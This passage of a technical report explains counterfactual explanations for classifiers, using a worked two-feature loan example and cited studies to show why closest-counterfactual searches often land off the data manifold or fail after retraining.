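# Counterfactual Explanations and the Data Manifold: Generated Points and Nearest Training Points

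## What is a counterfactual explanation, and when is it off the data manifold?

A counterfactual explanation explains a machine-learning model's decision by describing a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave an example that much later work has drawn on, in which a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what would have to change to get a better one. None of this requires the applicant to understand the inner workings of the model, which may have millions of parameters.

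The model here is a classifier, a function that takes a list of numbers (features) describing a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" or "refuse". *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) gives the example of Alice, a mortgage applicant with four features: income, credit score, education and age. She is therefore a point in a four-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions of approval and refusal, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. Alice is the query, the point whose classification someone wants explained. A counterfactual is a point on the other side of the boundary that the bank shows her for comparison, and the difference between the two points is the explanation.

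There are countless such points. If £45,000 is enough for the loan, £450,000 presumably is too, but the applicant would learn very little from the larger figure. Wachter and colleagues therefore asked for the smallest change that alters the outcome, which they called the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy.

### The closest counterfactual as an optimisation problem

They wrote the search as

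$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual, $f_w$ is the trained model with fixed weights $w$, and $y'$ is the output the applicant wants. The first term is a prediction loss, the squared difference between the model's output for $x'$ and $y'$. The second, $d(x,x')$, is the distance between the candidate and the query, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to that distance. Because the expression is maximised over $\lambda$, it grows without limit for any $x'$ that misses the target, so the solution is the nearest point that hits it. Verma and colleagues and, more recently, *CounterFlow* (2026) therefore state the problem in constrained form, as minimising $d(x,x')$ subject to $f(x')=y'$.

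In practice, Wachter and colleagues repeatedly solved for $x'$ and raised $\lambda$ until the output was close enough to $y'$. They used the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. Because the search can get stuck in a poor local solution, they started it from several random points and kept the best result. The other results could serve as alternative explanations.

For the distance they proposed

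$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k=\operatorname{median}_j\bigl|X_{j,k}-\operatorname{median}_l X_{l,k}\bigr|,$$

where $k$ runs over the features and $X_{j,k}$ is the value of feature $k$ for person $j$ in the data. MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Take five people who earn 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90 thousand pounds. The median is 30, the absolute deviations from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 60, and the median of those is 10. A rise of £15,000 then adds 1.5 to the distance. The top earner could make ten times as much without affecting this figure, which is why Wachter and colleagues preferred it to the standard deviation. Dividing by it makes changes cheap in features that vary a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, favours solutions that leave most features exactly as they were.

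The choice of distance function affects which features the search changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would give a student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade-point average because its numerical range is much smaller than that of the exam score. After they restricted race to its two permitted codes, the search returned grade-point averages of -1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. With the MAD-weighted distance, it changed the exam score for all five students they reported, and race as well for two of them, but left their grade-point averages unchanged.

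Better weights helped here, but no term in the objective measures whether $x'$ resembles a real person. Each term of the distance concerns a single feature, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they treated the variables as independent. They also knew that barely visible changes to a photograph can flip the label an image classifier assigns, apparently because the altered picture falls slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that, for a counterfactual, coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much as being close to the original input.

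### Five properties

Later authors have turned these concerns into a list of desirable properties. The names have settled more than the measurements have.

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired class. Proximity is its closeness to the query under the chosen distance, and sparsity is how few features differ. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for generating counterfactuals, measures proximity as straight-line distance, while *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) adds up absolute differences, so a proximity figure is hard to interpret without its formula. Both measure sparsity by counting changed features. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) called a counterfactual good only if it differs from the query in one or two features. They conceded that the case for sparsity is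 psychological and that researchers on explanation had not specifically tested it. A sparser counterfactual can also be farther from the query, since one large change may cover more distance than several small ones.

Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) found three versions in the literature. The weakest requires only that each feature stay within its admissible range. It would rule out a grade-point average of 8.4, but it would allow an eighteen-year-old with a doctorate and thirty years' work experience, because each value is admissible on its own. A stricter version requires the combination of values to be likely. The third requires the counterfactual to be in the dataset or close to a typical example from it.

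Actionability is whether the person can make the change. The survey distinguishes it from plausibility with the case of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is denied a US visa. Students with similar records from other countries do get visas, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but he cannot act on it. Conversely, someone can take a series of feasible steps and arrive at a combination of features that hardly anybody has. How much actionability matters depends on the use. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that "be younger" is useless as advice, but a counterfactual that changes only age is what someone needs to contest a decision as age discrimination.

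### A lender with two features

A small invented case makes the remaining ideas concrete. A lender records each customer's income, $x_1$, and spending, $x_2$, and standardises both, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The two rise together. Their difference, $x_2-x_1$, has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, which puts the correlation at 0.995. On a plot the customers form a narrow band along the diagonal. In the past the lender approved those with high values of both features and refused those with low values, and a model trained on these records now approves an applicant when

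$$4x_1-2x_2\ge 0.$$

The records barely constrain the weight on spending, though a negative weight may look like sound banking. A customer with income $x_1$ has spending $x_1+e$, where $e$ is her small deviation from the diagonal. Her score is then $4x_1-2(x_1+e)=2x_1-2e$. Since $e$ is typically around 0.1, the score has the same sign as income for everyone except people very near the average. The model therefore fits the data well, but so would the rule $x_1+x_2\ge 0$, which gives the same customer a score of $2x_1+e$.

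The query is an applicant at $(-1,-1)$, one standard deviation below average on both features. She is an ordinary customer, in the middle of the band. Her score is $-4+2=-2$, and the model rejects her application. The search methods in later sections find several different counterfactuals for her.

### Support, density and manifold

To ask whether a counterfactual fits the data is to ask at least three different things, which papers on the subject often run together.

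A point belongs to the support of a distribution if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. This can be a very weak condition. If income and spending follow a joint normal distribution, the support is the whole plane, so it contains every counterfactual, even a customer at $(1, 2.5)$, whose spending exceeds her income by fifteen times the usual deviation.

Density measures how much probability there is around a point, relative to the size of the neighbourhood. It is about $10^{49}$ times lower at $(1, 2.5)$ than at the nearest point of the diagonal, so a requirement of high density excludes this point, while a requirement of support does not. In *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) define a plausible counterfactual as the closest point that has the desired class and at which the density of that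 class is at least some threshold $\delta$. Someone has to choose $\delta$, and the density has to be estimated. Using the density of the desired class matters because a point can lie among plenty of real customers, nearly all of whom the lender refused.

A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue, possibly bent, inside a larger space. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) uses the term "manifold hypothesis" for the assumption that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a manifold of low dimension. Photographs are the usual example, since nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Some authors take the hypothesis literally, and *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) restates it as the claim that the data fall on the manifold with probability 1. The data then have no density in the ordinary sense. If the lender's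 customers all had $x_2=x_1$ exactly, they would lie on a line, which has no area, so one would have to measure probability per unit of length along it. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) treats exact support on a manifold as a useful assumption even if it is slightly wrong. It is slightly wrong for the lender's data, because a deviation of 0.1 spreads them into a thin band around the line.

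A point near the manifold can still have no data near it. The point $(6,6)$ lies exactly on the diagonal, but it is six standard deviations above the average on both features, so the lender will almost certainly never meet such a customer. Some data also have high-density regions without any thin structure, as when two unrelated features fill a patch of the plane.

Papers often blur these distinctions. The 2020 survey of recourse describes methods that look for likely feature values as finding points close to the data manifold. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) uses the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, and states that this ensures the counterfactual lies on the manifold of the target class. The score can show only that the point is not unusually isolated. *RecourseBench* measures plausibility as the average distance to the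 nearest training examples, which requires fitting neither a density nor a manifold. For most purposes this loose usage does little harm, because all these measures would reject $(1, 2.5)$. "Data manifold" has come to mean, roughly, wherever real data are reasonably common, and "off-manifold" wherever there are few or none. This report uses the terms in that sense from here on, except where the geometry itself matters.

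### Validity away from the data

We check validity by running the model on the counterfactual and reading off the class. This looks easier than checking the other four properties, but the result may not be very informative.

Training picks the weights that minimise the model's error summed over the training examples, usually with some added preference for simpler weights. Points far from every example are not in that sum. The model still returns an output for them, because its formula accepts any numbers, but the output depends on how that type of model extrapolates beyond its data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes almost exactly the lender's situation, in which two features depend strongly on each other. No training example pairs a large value of one with a small value of the other, so predictions for such pairs mostly reflect how the learning method extrapolates.

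Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give the algebra behind this. If the data satisfy a constraint, some expression that equals zero for every real case, then one can add multiples of that expression to the model without altering a single prediction on real data. For the lender the expression is $x_2-x_1$, which is zero up to the small deviation. Adding three times it to the trained score gives

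$$4x_1-2x_2+3(x_2-x_1)=x_1+x_2,$$

which is the alternative rule from before. Among actual customers the two rules differ only on people close to the average. At $(1, 2.5)$ the first gives $-1$ and refuses, and the second gives $3.5$ and approves. The lender's records cannot settle which is right, since they contain nobody like that. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) goes a step further: points outside the data distribution have no natural labels, so it is unclear how one would even measure a model's performance on them.

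A valid counterfactual far from the data still describes the lender's model accurately. An applicant with those features would get whatever the model returns, so the counterfactual guarantees the outcome as long as the classifier stays the same, as Verma and colleagues note. Freiesleben and König accept that queries outside the data reveal something real about a model, which is useful for debugging and testing robustness. But they think most users of explanations care about how a model behaves where it is at least supposed to perform well. That seems right for the refused applicant, who wants to know what separates her from the people who got loans. A counterfactual far from the data may have very little to do with those people.

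## Why do searches for the closest counterfactual end where there is little data?

The refused applicant at $(-1,-1)$ has a score of $-2$ and needs at least 0. With two features and a straight boundary, we can work out her closest counterfactual by hand. Even in this simple case, it lies far outside the band of real customers.

### The shortest step to a straight boundary

Write the lender's score as $w\cdot x$ with $w=(4,-2)$, and let $\delta$ be the change to the applicant's features. The change has to raise her score by 2, so $w\cdot\delta=2$. A step of fixed length raises the score most when it points in the same direction as $w$. The shortest sufficient step therefore runs along $w$:

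$$\delta=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|^2}\,w=\frac{2}{20}(4,-2)=(0.4,-0.2),\qquad \|\delta\|=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.447.$$

This puts the counterfactual at $(-0.6,-1.2)$. To reach it, she would have to earn 0.4 standard deviations more and spend 0.2 less. Both new values are common among customers, but the combination is rare. Her spending would be 0.6 below her income, which is six times the usual deviation from the diagonal. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, about one customer in five hundred million is that far from the diagonal.

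To see where the step went, split the weights into a part along the band of customers and a part across it:

$$w=(1,1)+(3,-3).$$

The part of $w$ along the band has squared length 2, and the part across it has squared length 18. Since the step is a multiple of $w$, 90% of its squared length is across the band. Yet the across part accounts for only about 2% of the variation in real customers' scores. It adds $-3(x_2-x_1)$ to the score, typically about 0.3 in size, while the along part adds $x_1+x_2$, typically about 2.

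Training does little to determine the part of the weights that points across the diagonal. Gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights by adding multiples of the training examples. If every customer lay exactly on the diagonal, every update would point along the diagonal too, and the across part would keep its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrank it. In a band of width 0.1, the examples do change the across part, but only weakly, and some of that change is noise. A direction in which the data barely vary can therefore have a large weight with almost no effect on the fit, and the shortest step to a counterfactual moves mostly in directions with large weights. The alternative rule $x_1+x_2\ge 0$ has no across part, so its closest counterfactual for the same applicant is $(0,0)$, the average customer.

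She could also reach approval under the original rule without leaving the diagonal. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the diagonal, a step of length $t$ along the diagonal raises the score by $t\,\|w\|\cos\theta$, so the required length is

$$t=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|\cos\theta}.$$

Staying on the diagonal multiplies the shortest distance by $1/\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the diagonal. In this example $\cos\theta=\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.316$, so the step along the diagonal is 3.16 times as long as the shortest one. It ends at $(0,0)$, at a distance of 1.414. If the weights pointed along the diagonal, there would be no extra distance, and as they turn towards the perpendicular, the extra distance grows without limit. Judging a generator by proximity alone therefore favors counterfactuals outside the band.

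### Changing only one feature

Changing only one feature doesn't keep the counterfactual near the data in this example, even though the other feature keeps a real person's value. If only income changes, the applicant needs $4x_1+2=0$, so she moves to $(-0.5,-1)$. That point is 0.5 away, barely more than the minimum distance, but it is still five deviations off the diagonal. If only spending changes, she has to cut it to $-2$, which puts her ten deviations off.

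The first of these points is closest under the MAD-weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues, because that distance adds up absolute changes and the two features have the same spread. With a linear score, minimizing such a distance puts the whole change into the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance. But when features move together in the data, real customers do not change in one feature while staying the same in the other.

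Artelt and Hammer (2021) point out in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations* that showing someone a list of changed features assumes each feature could change independently of the rest. They compared an ordinary search with one in which changing a feature also shifted the features correlated with it. For one flower in the Iris dataset, which records four measurements per plant, the ordinary search changed only the first measurement, lowering it by 1.53 standard deviations. The other search lowered the fourth by 1.37, which also moved the first and third slightly, so its explanation named only the fourth. In most of their comparisons both searches changed the same features, but on a breast-cancer dataset they differed by about two features on average.

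### Curved boundaries, many features and categories

Neural networks rarely have straight boundaries, but the shortest line from the query to a smooth curved boundary still meets it at a right angle. The step to the boundary is therefore parallel to the gradient of the score at the meeting point, the direction in which the score rises fastest. This gradient plays the same role as $w$ does for a straight boundary. If it is mostly perpendicular to the data manifold, the step also runs mostly perpendicular to the manifold.

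Curvature adds a second problem. Where there are no training examples to fix the position of a curved boundary, part of it may bulge towards the query. A search for the nearest crossing will find that part because it is close. Overfitting should make this worse. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) summarises a line of research that links overfitting to smaller average margins, meaning shorter distances from training points to the boundary. The counterfactuals of overfitted models therefore look better on proximity, for a reason unrelated to the people in the data.

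More features usually mean more directions across the data. Suppose the lender also stores 1,000 readings that are zero for every customer, and training leaves each reading's weight at its starting value of 0.5. No customer's score changes, but the squared length of $w$ rises from 20 to 270, and the distance to the boundary drops from 0.447 to 0.122. In the closest counterfactual, income rises by only 0.03, spending falls by 0.015, and each reading changes by less than 0.004. Together, the changes in the readings supply 93% of the score the applicant was missing. This explanation is useless to her, and if the readings were pixels in a photograph, she might not even see the changes.

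In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) derived how far the closest counterfactual moves when random noise of unit variance is added to every feature of a query. For a linear classifier with $d$ features, the noise moves the query by an expected squared distance of $d$ and the counterfactual by $d-1$. The counterfactual moves slightly less because the shortest step corrects only the query's position along $w$ and copies its position in all other directions. They concluded that instability grows with dimension, but the counterfactual moves further in higher dimensions because the noise moves the query further.

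Categorical features leave gaps that contain no data at all. A program typically encodes employment status as one column for "employed" and another for "unemployed", with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the other. Suppose a model gives these columns weights of 1 and $-1$ and approves scores of at least 0. An unemployed applicant is at $(0,1)$ with a score of $-1$, and her closest counterfactual is $(0.5,0.5)$, half employed and half unemployed. Rounding this to a real category gives either "employed" or "unemployed", and the latter is the application that was refused. Restricting a feature to its permitted codes, as Wachter and colleagues did with race, avoids half-categories but still allows impossible combinations of feature values.

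### What common search methods do

In its simplest form, gradient search starts at the query and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the score of the desired class. On the lender's model, every step points along $w$, so the path leads straight to $(-0.6,-1.2)$. The search can continue past this point. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) describes the common version, which continues until the model reaches a chosen level of confidence. If the lender turned scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, 99% confidence would require a score of 4.6, and the search would end near $(0.32,-1.66)$, almost twenty deviations off the diagonal. Requiring higher confidence makes the counterfactual nominally more valid but moves it further from any customer.

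Gradients are unavailable for models that only return a class, and for decision trees they are zero almost everywhere. Growing Spheres, which Thibault Laugel and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only the model's predicted classes. It draws random points in a ball around the query. If any of them has the desired class, it shrinks the ball until none does. It then samples successive shells outwards until it finds points of the desired class, and keeps the one closest to the query. Finally, it restores features to their original values, smallest change first, for as long as the point keeps the desired class.

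With enough samples on the lender's model, the first approved point appears just beyond $(-0.6,-1.2)$. Restoring the spending there would bring the score back to about $-0.4$, so the last step reverses no changes. In two dimensions, random sampling therefore ends in the same place as following the gradient. With many features, random sampling has another problem, whatever the model's weights. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has on average only $k/d$ of its squared length along a $k$-dimensional manifold. For the lender with 1,002 columns and customers along a line, that fraction is about 0.1 per cent, so nearly every sample is off the manifold.

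DiCE, by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), returns several counterfactuals at once so that the user has a choice. It searches for a set $c_1,\dots,c_k$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y'\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}.$$

The first two terms are the familiar ones, averaged over the set, and the determinant rewards variety. For two counterfactuals it equals $1-1/(1+d(c_1,c_2))^2$, which is 0 if they coincide and approaches 1 as they move apart. On the lender's model, the pair spreads out along the boundary, where spending is always twice income. One might be at $(-0.2,-0.4)$ and the other at $(-1,-2)$, each at distance 1 from the applicant. The first is two deviations off the diagonal, a real improvement on the closest point, while the second is ten deviations off. Rewarding diversity can therefore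 produce a plausible counterfactual by chance, but the objective doesn't reward plausibility, and the user sees both counterfactuals presented as equals.

### The same search as an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err, like the barely changed photographs that Wachter and colleagues had in mind. Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024) note in *CF-OPT* that finding one is the same optimisation as finding a counterfactual for a classifier, since both look for the closest input that flips the prediction. Their own system predicts how hard each part of a map from the game Warcraft is to cross, then computes the easiest route. A counterfactual is an altered map on which a different route is better. A plain search over pixels changed the route, but nobody could have learned why from the map it returned, which looked the same as the original. They had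 to magnify the difference tenfold to show it.

Dombrowski and colleagues show a similar failure on portraits of celebrities. Gradient search changed a "not blond" picture so that the network classified it as blond with 99% confidence, although the change to the pixels resembled unstructured noise. Their explanation is that the gradient runs at right angles to the decision boundary and, where the data occupy few of the available dimensions, is very likely to run at right angles to the data too. They checked this with a generative model, a network trained to translate between images and a simpler set of coordinates. The adversarial pictures were no more unusual than the originals when measured in pixels, but they lay further away in the simpler coordinates, as expected of points off the manifold. This evidence depends on how well the generative model has learned the data, but it fits the geometry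 of the linear case.

If adversarial examples and counterfactuals come from the same optimisation, they must differ in what else is required of the result. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, so the person in a portrait labelled blond must still not be blond, whereas a counterfactual can be classified correctly. An applicant with a higher income may deserve the loan, and the model can be right about both her and her counterfactual. The two also differ in purpose, because an attacker benefits if the change goes unnoticed, while an explanation fails if it does.

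Dombrowski and colleagues require a counterfactual to lie on the data manifold, and they also measure its distance along the manifold instead of straight through pixel space. Slightly rotating a handwritten digit changes many pixels by a lot, but they count it as a tiny change because the image remains a digit throughout. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) also attribute the problem to how distance is measured. They argue that the objective of Wachter and colleagues is ambiguous because the choice of metric determines whether the smallest change is meaningful or adversarial. The lender's case supports this. For the same model and applicant, measuring each step relative to how much customers vary in its direction moves the closest counterfactual from $(-0.6,-1.2)$ to about $(-0.01,-0.03)$, practically on the diagonal.

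With images, a person can usually tell an attack from an explanation by looking at the result. This is harder with tables of numbers, because nobody can see at a glance that $(-0.6,-1.2)$ is an impossible customer. There may also be no correct decision about such a customer against which to judge the model's. It is therefore easier to mistake an off-manifold loan counterfactual for good advice than to mistake a noisy portrait for a picture of a blond woman.

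### How often does a flip end near real data?

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured how models differ in this respect in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of eight pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The data ranged from simple shapes and handwritten digits to chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters with plot summaries. For each example, they ran a gradient search in the embedding space towards the class the model ranked second. The search had to stay within a ball of fixed radius and stopped when the label flipped or it reached its step limit.

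They then computed the distance to the boundary and the local support for every example. They estimated the distance to the boundary by dividing the score gap between the top two classes by the length of that gap's gradient. For a linear classifier, this gives $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, the formula that gave 0.447 for the loan applicant. Local support is the distance to the twentieth-nearest example of the target class. A supported flip changes the label and ends near enough to target-class examples, while an unsupported flip changes the label but ends where those examples are scarce. In the remaining cases, the search never changes the label.

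All three outcomes occurred. Across models, the rate of supported flips closely tracked the overall flip rate. This is more encouraging than the lender's example would suggest, but any particular flip may still be unsupported. Chest X-rays were the hardest case, with more failed searches and fewer supported flips. Gemou and colleagues attribute this to the subtle differences between healthy and diseased lungs, which the encoders do not separate cleanly. On held-out examples, distance to the boundary predicted the outcomes far better than the model's accuracy did, and adding local support improved the predictions further.

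The most striking comparison is between two models for handwritten digits, one using the image encoder ResNet-50 and the other using ViT. Their accuracies differed by only 0.01, but the shares of examples whose label the search could flip differed by 65 percentage points. In the closest-matched pairs on the other four datasets, accuracy differed by at most 0.02 and flip rates by 15 to 53 points.

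Some of that gap may come from how it was measured. The search used the same radius and step size for both encoders, but a distance of 1 may not mean the same thing in two different embedding spaces. Gemou and colleagues varied these settings and found that the ranking of models mostly held, with larger shifts when they changed the radius or the step size. Even when the ranking holds, the size of the gap can change considerably.

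A second experiment avoids the mismatch between spaces by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear classifier, with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. On film reviews encoded by the language model BERT, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, while the flip rate varied by 33 points. With one combination of image and text encoders for the posters and plots, accuracy varied by 0.02 and the flip rate by 59 points. The flip rate varied little for other combinations, such as ViT on chest X-rays, where the range was 6 points.

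The lender's two rules show how this can happen. They agree on nearly every customer, yet the refused applicant is 0.447 from the boundary under the first rule and 1.414 under the second. A search with a radius of 1 would therefore find a flip only under the first. That rule would look better on such a test, even though the flip is six deviations away from any ordinary customer.

Gemou and colleagues also strengthened the penalty on large weights, and found that boundaries moved away from the data and flips became rarer while accuracy hardly changed. The cause of the rarer flips is less clear here, because their search takes steps in proportion to the classifier's weights. A stronger penalty therefore also shortens the steps, so some searches may have run out of time. They acknowledge that a flip in embedding space need not correspond to any plausible image or text. A doctor can't read an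 embedding, even one close to those of real X-rays, and would need to see the X-ray itself.

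## What goes wrong when a model is queried far from its training data?

A random forest classifies a point by a vote among many decision trees, each of which divides the feature space into boxes. Where training examples are scarce, these boxes can overlap so that the forest classifies a small region as "approve" even though it contains no approved customer and borders no region that does. A search for the closest counterfactual may well end in such a region. The bank would then advise an applicant to make changes that lead to approval only because of how the boxes happen to overlap.

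Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, show a pocket of this kind on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points. Their forest of three trees classified 98% of held-out points correctly, but it assigned a small square inside one class's region to the other class, even though the square contained no training points from that class. Held-out accuracy was unlikely to reveal the square because almost no real points fall there.

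### Justified counterfactuals

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path joins it to a real example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. Formally, a training example $a$ justifies the counterfactual $x'$ if the classifier $f$ gives $a$ its correct label, $f(x')=f(a)$, and there is a continuous path $h$ with

$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=x',\qquad f(h(t))=f(x')\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,1].$$

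The label of $a$ has to be correct because otherwise a single misclassified customer inside a pocket would justify everything around her.

When a model returns only a class for each input, nobody can check every point on a path. A chain of points therefore replaces the path, with all the points in the same class and each less than a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the next. The chain can jump across a gap narrower than $\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a better approximation.

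Their test for a query $x$ starts by finding $a_0$, the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in a different class from $x$. Since $a_0$ is itself a correctly classified training example, it counts as justified, and its distance from $x$ is a sensible limit for the search. They draw many random points from the ball around $x$ that reaches to $a_0$, classify them, and set $\varepsilon$ to the largest distance between any sample and its nearest neighbour. Then they take the samples in $a_0$'s class and link every pair closer than $\varepsilon$, which divides them into clusters. The samples in the same cluster as $a_0$ are justified.

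The other clusters may still connect to a training example outside the ball, or to $a_0$ by a path that leaves it. To check, the procedure samples points in the shell between $a_0$ and the next-nearest correctly classified example, attaches them to the clusters they touch, and continues outwards shell by shell. A cluster that stops growing before it reaches a training example is a pocket, and its points are unjustified.

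They ran this test on the held-out cases of four datasets with a forest of 200 trees, and on the Boston housing data also with a support vector machine, which draws smoother boundaries. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The lowest figure was for the support vector machine on Boston housing, where the forest had 63%, and the highest was for predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The mean share of sampled counterfactuals around a case that were unjustified ranged from 0.05% on the Iris flowers to 26.6% on the defendants, with a standard deviation of 31 points across defendants. Part of this variation may come from the test itself, since a case deep inside its own class gets a larger ball, which has more room for pockets.

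A pocket in the neighbourhood does harm only if a generator places a counterfactual in it. Laugel and colleagues therefore selected the vulnerable cases, those with an unjustified share of at least a quarter, and ran three generators on them: Growing Spheres; HCLS, which looks for the point within a fixed distance where the model is most confident; and LORE, which tries to change few features. Depending on the dataset and generator, 63% to 100% of the counterfactuals were justified.

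They interpret this as a failure of the generators, which seems fair for Iris, where HCLS and Growing Spheres both scored 63%. On the defendants, however, the three generators scored 94% to 98%, even though at least a quarter of the counterfactuals sampled around each of these people were unjustified. The generators therefore landed in pockets much less often than random sampling would have.

The Iris figures are also inconsistent. The test set has about 45 flowers, and a single vulnerable one would raise the mean unjustified share above 0.5%. The reported 0.05% may therefore be the fraction 0.05, or 5%, mislabelled as a percentage.

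### Connected to the data but far from it

The lender's model approves everything on one side of a straight line. If it approves two points, it also approves every point on the segment between them. Any correctly approved customer therefore justifies every approved point on the plane. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, which also has a straight boundary, cannot produce an unjustified counterfactual.

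Yet the refused applicant's closest counterfactual, $(-0.6,-1.2)$, meets this definition despite lying six standard deviations off the diagonal. The score climbs steadily from 0 to 2 along the segment from there to an approved customer at $(1,1)$, so the segment never crosses the boundary. Halfway along, at $(0.2,-0.1)$, spending is still three deviations below income, so the first half of the path runs through space where the lender has hardly any customers. The definition allows this because it depends only on the classes along the path. It rules out isolated pockets but no other way of being far from the data. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples also meet their criterion. If so, a portrait with invisible noise that changes its label to "blond" would count as justified.

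In a companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) treat closeness to the data as a separate property. They divide the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified example of its class by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one Iris flower, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres had a ratio of 0.82, so it was about as close to the data as the data points are to each other, while the one from HCLS had a ratio of 12.98. For the lender, the nearest correctly approved customers are about 1.3 away from $(-0.6,-1.2)$. If they are 0.05 apart, the ratio is about 26.

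A counterfactual can also be close to real examples and still lie in a region that contains no training examples. With a support vector machine tuned to form such regions, 17.8% of the counterfactuals for the Iris dataset had no connection to the data. A generator that checks only for closeness or only for connection can therefore still fail on the other.

### Advice that fails after retraining

Suppose the applicant follows the advice and returns to the bank at $(-0.6,-1.2)$. In the meantime the bank has retrained its model on much the same records and now uses the weights $(1,1)$. Her score is

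$$-0.6-1.2=-1.8,$$

and the bank refuses her again. Under this rule she started at $-2$, so her efforts have closed only a tenth of the gap. The two rules differ by $3(x_2-x_1)$, which is small for real customers but $-1.8$ at her new position.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when a prediction problem has competing models whose predictions conflict. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) credits the term to Charles Marx and colleagues. Gemou and colleagues' retrained classifiers are an example, with matching accuracies but very different flip rates.

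In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) compared generators that look for the closest counterfactual with one that also tries to stay in regions where there are data. That generator used an autoencoder, a network that compresses records into a few numbers and rebuilds them, and searched among the compressed versions. The researchers generated counterfactuals for one credit model, then checked whether other models with an error rate within 0.05 of the original's gave the same answer. Some tests used models of the same type as the original, while others moved from random forests to linear models or the other way round.

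The autoencoder's counterfactuals remained valid more often on almost every model. The exception was HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, where they did slightly worse when moved from forests to linear models. The autoencoder's counterfactuals also required people to make larger changes.

One applicant in their data shows the benefit of the larger changes. He had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. The counterfactual from a generator built for linear models reduced the number of payments 30 to 59 days late to two, but raised the number 60 to 89 days late from zero to two. Each number is admissible by itself, and the model would have approved the result. The autoencoder's counterfactual had no late payments.

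Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive a limit on how much farther away a counterfactual is when it must stay near the data. With a perfect generative model, the distance should less than double. The lender's applicant is a counterexample. If all customers lie exactly on the diagonal, her closest approved point there is $(0,0)$, which is 3.16 times as far away as the unrestricted one. The limit does hold for the point on the diagonal nearest to $(-0.6,-1.2)$, which is $(-0.9,-0.9)$, but the model refuses that customer. Both rules approve $(0,0)$, and it is the closest point on the whole plane that they both approve. If she needs a point that both rules approve because the bank might switch between them, staying on the diagonal adds no distance.

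### Retrained neural networks

The lender's two rules are an extreme pair. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested whether counterfactuals keep their class after much smaller changes to training, using neural networks and six tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a base network and computed counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks with different random starting weights, and another 100 that each lacked a single training example. Their invalidation rate is the average share of these networks that give a counterfactual a different class from the base network. Cross-model robustness is one minus this rate.

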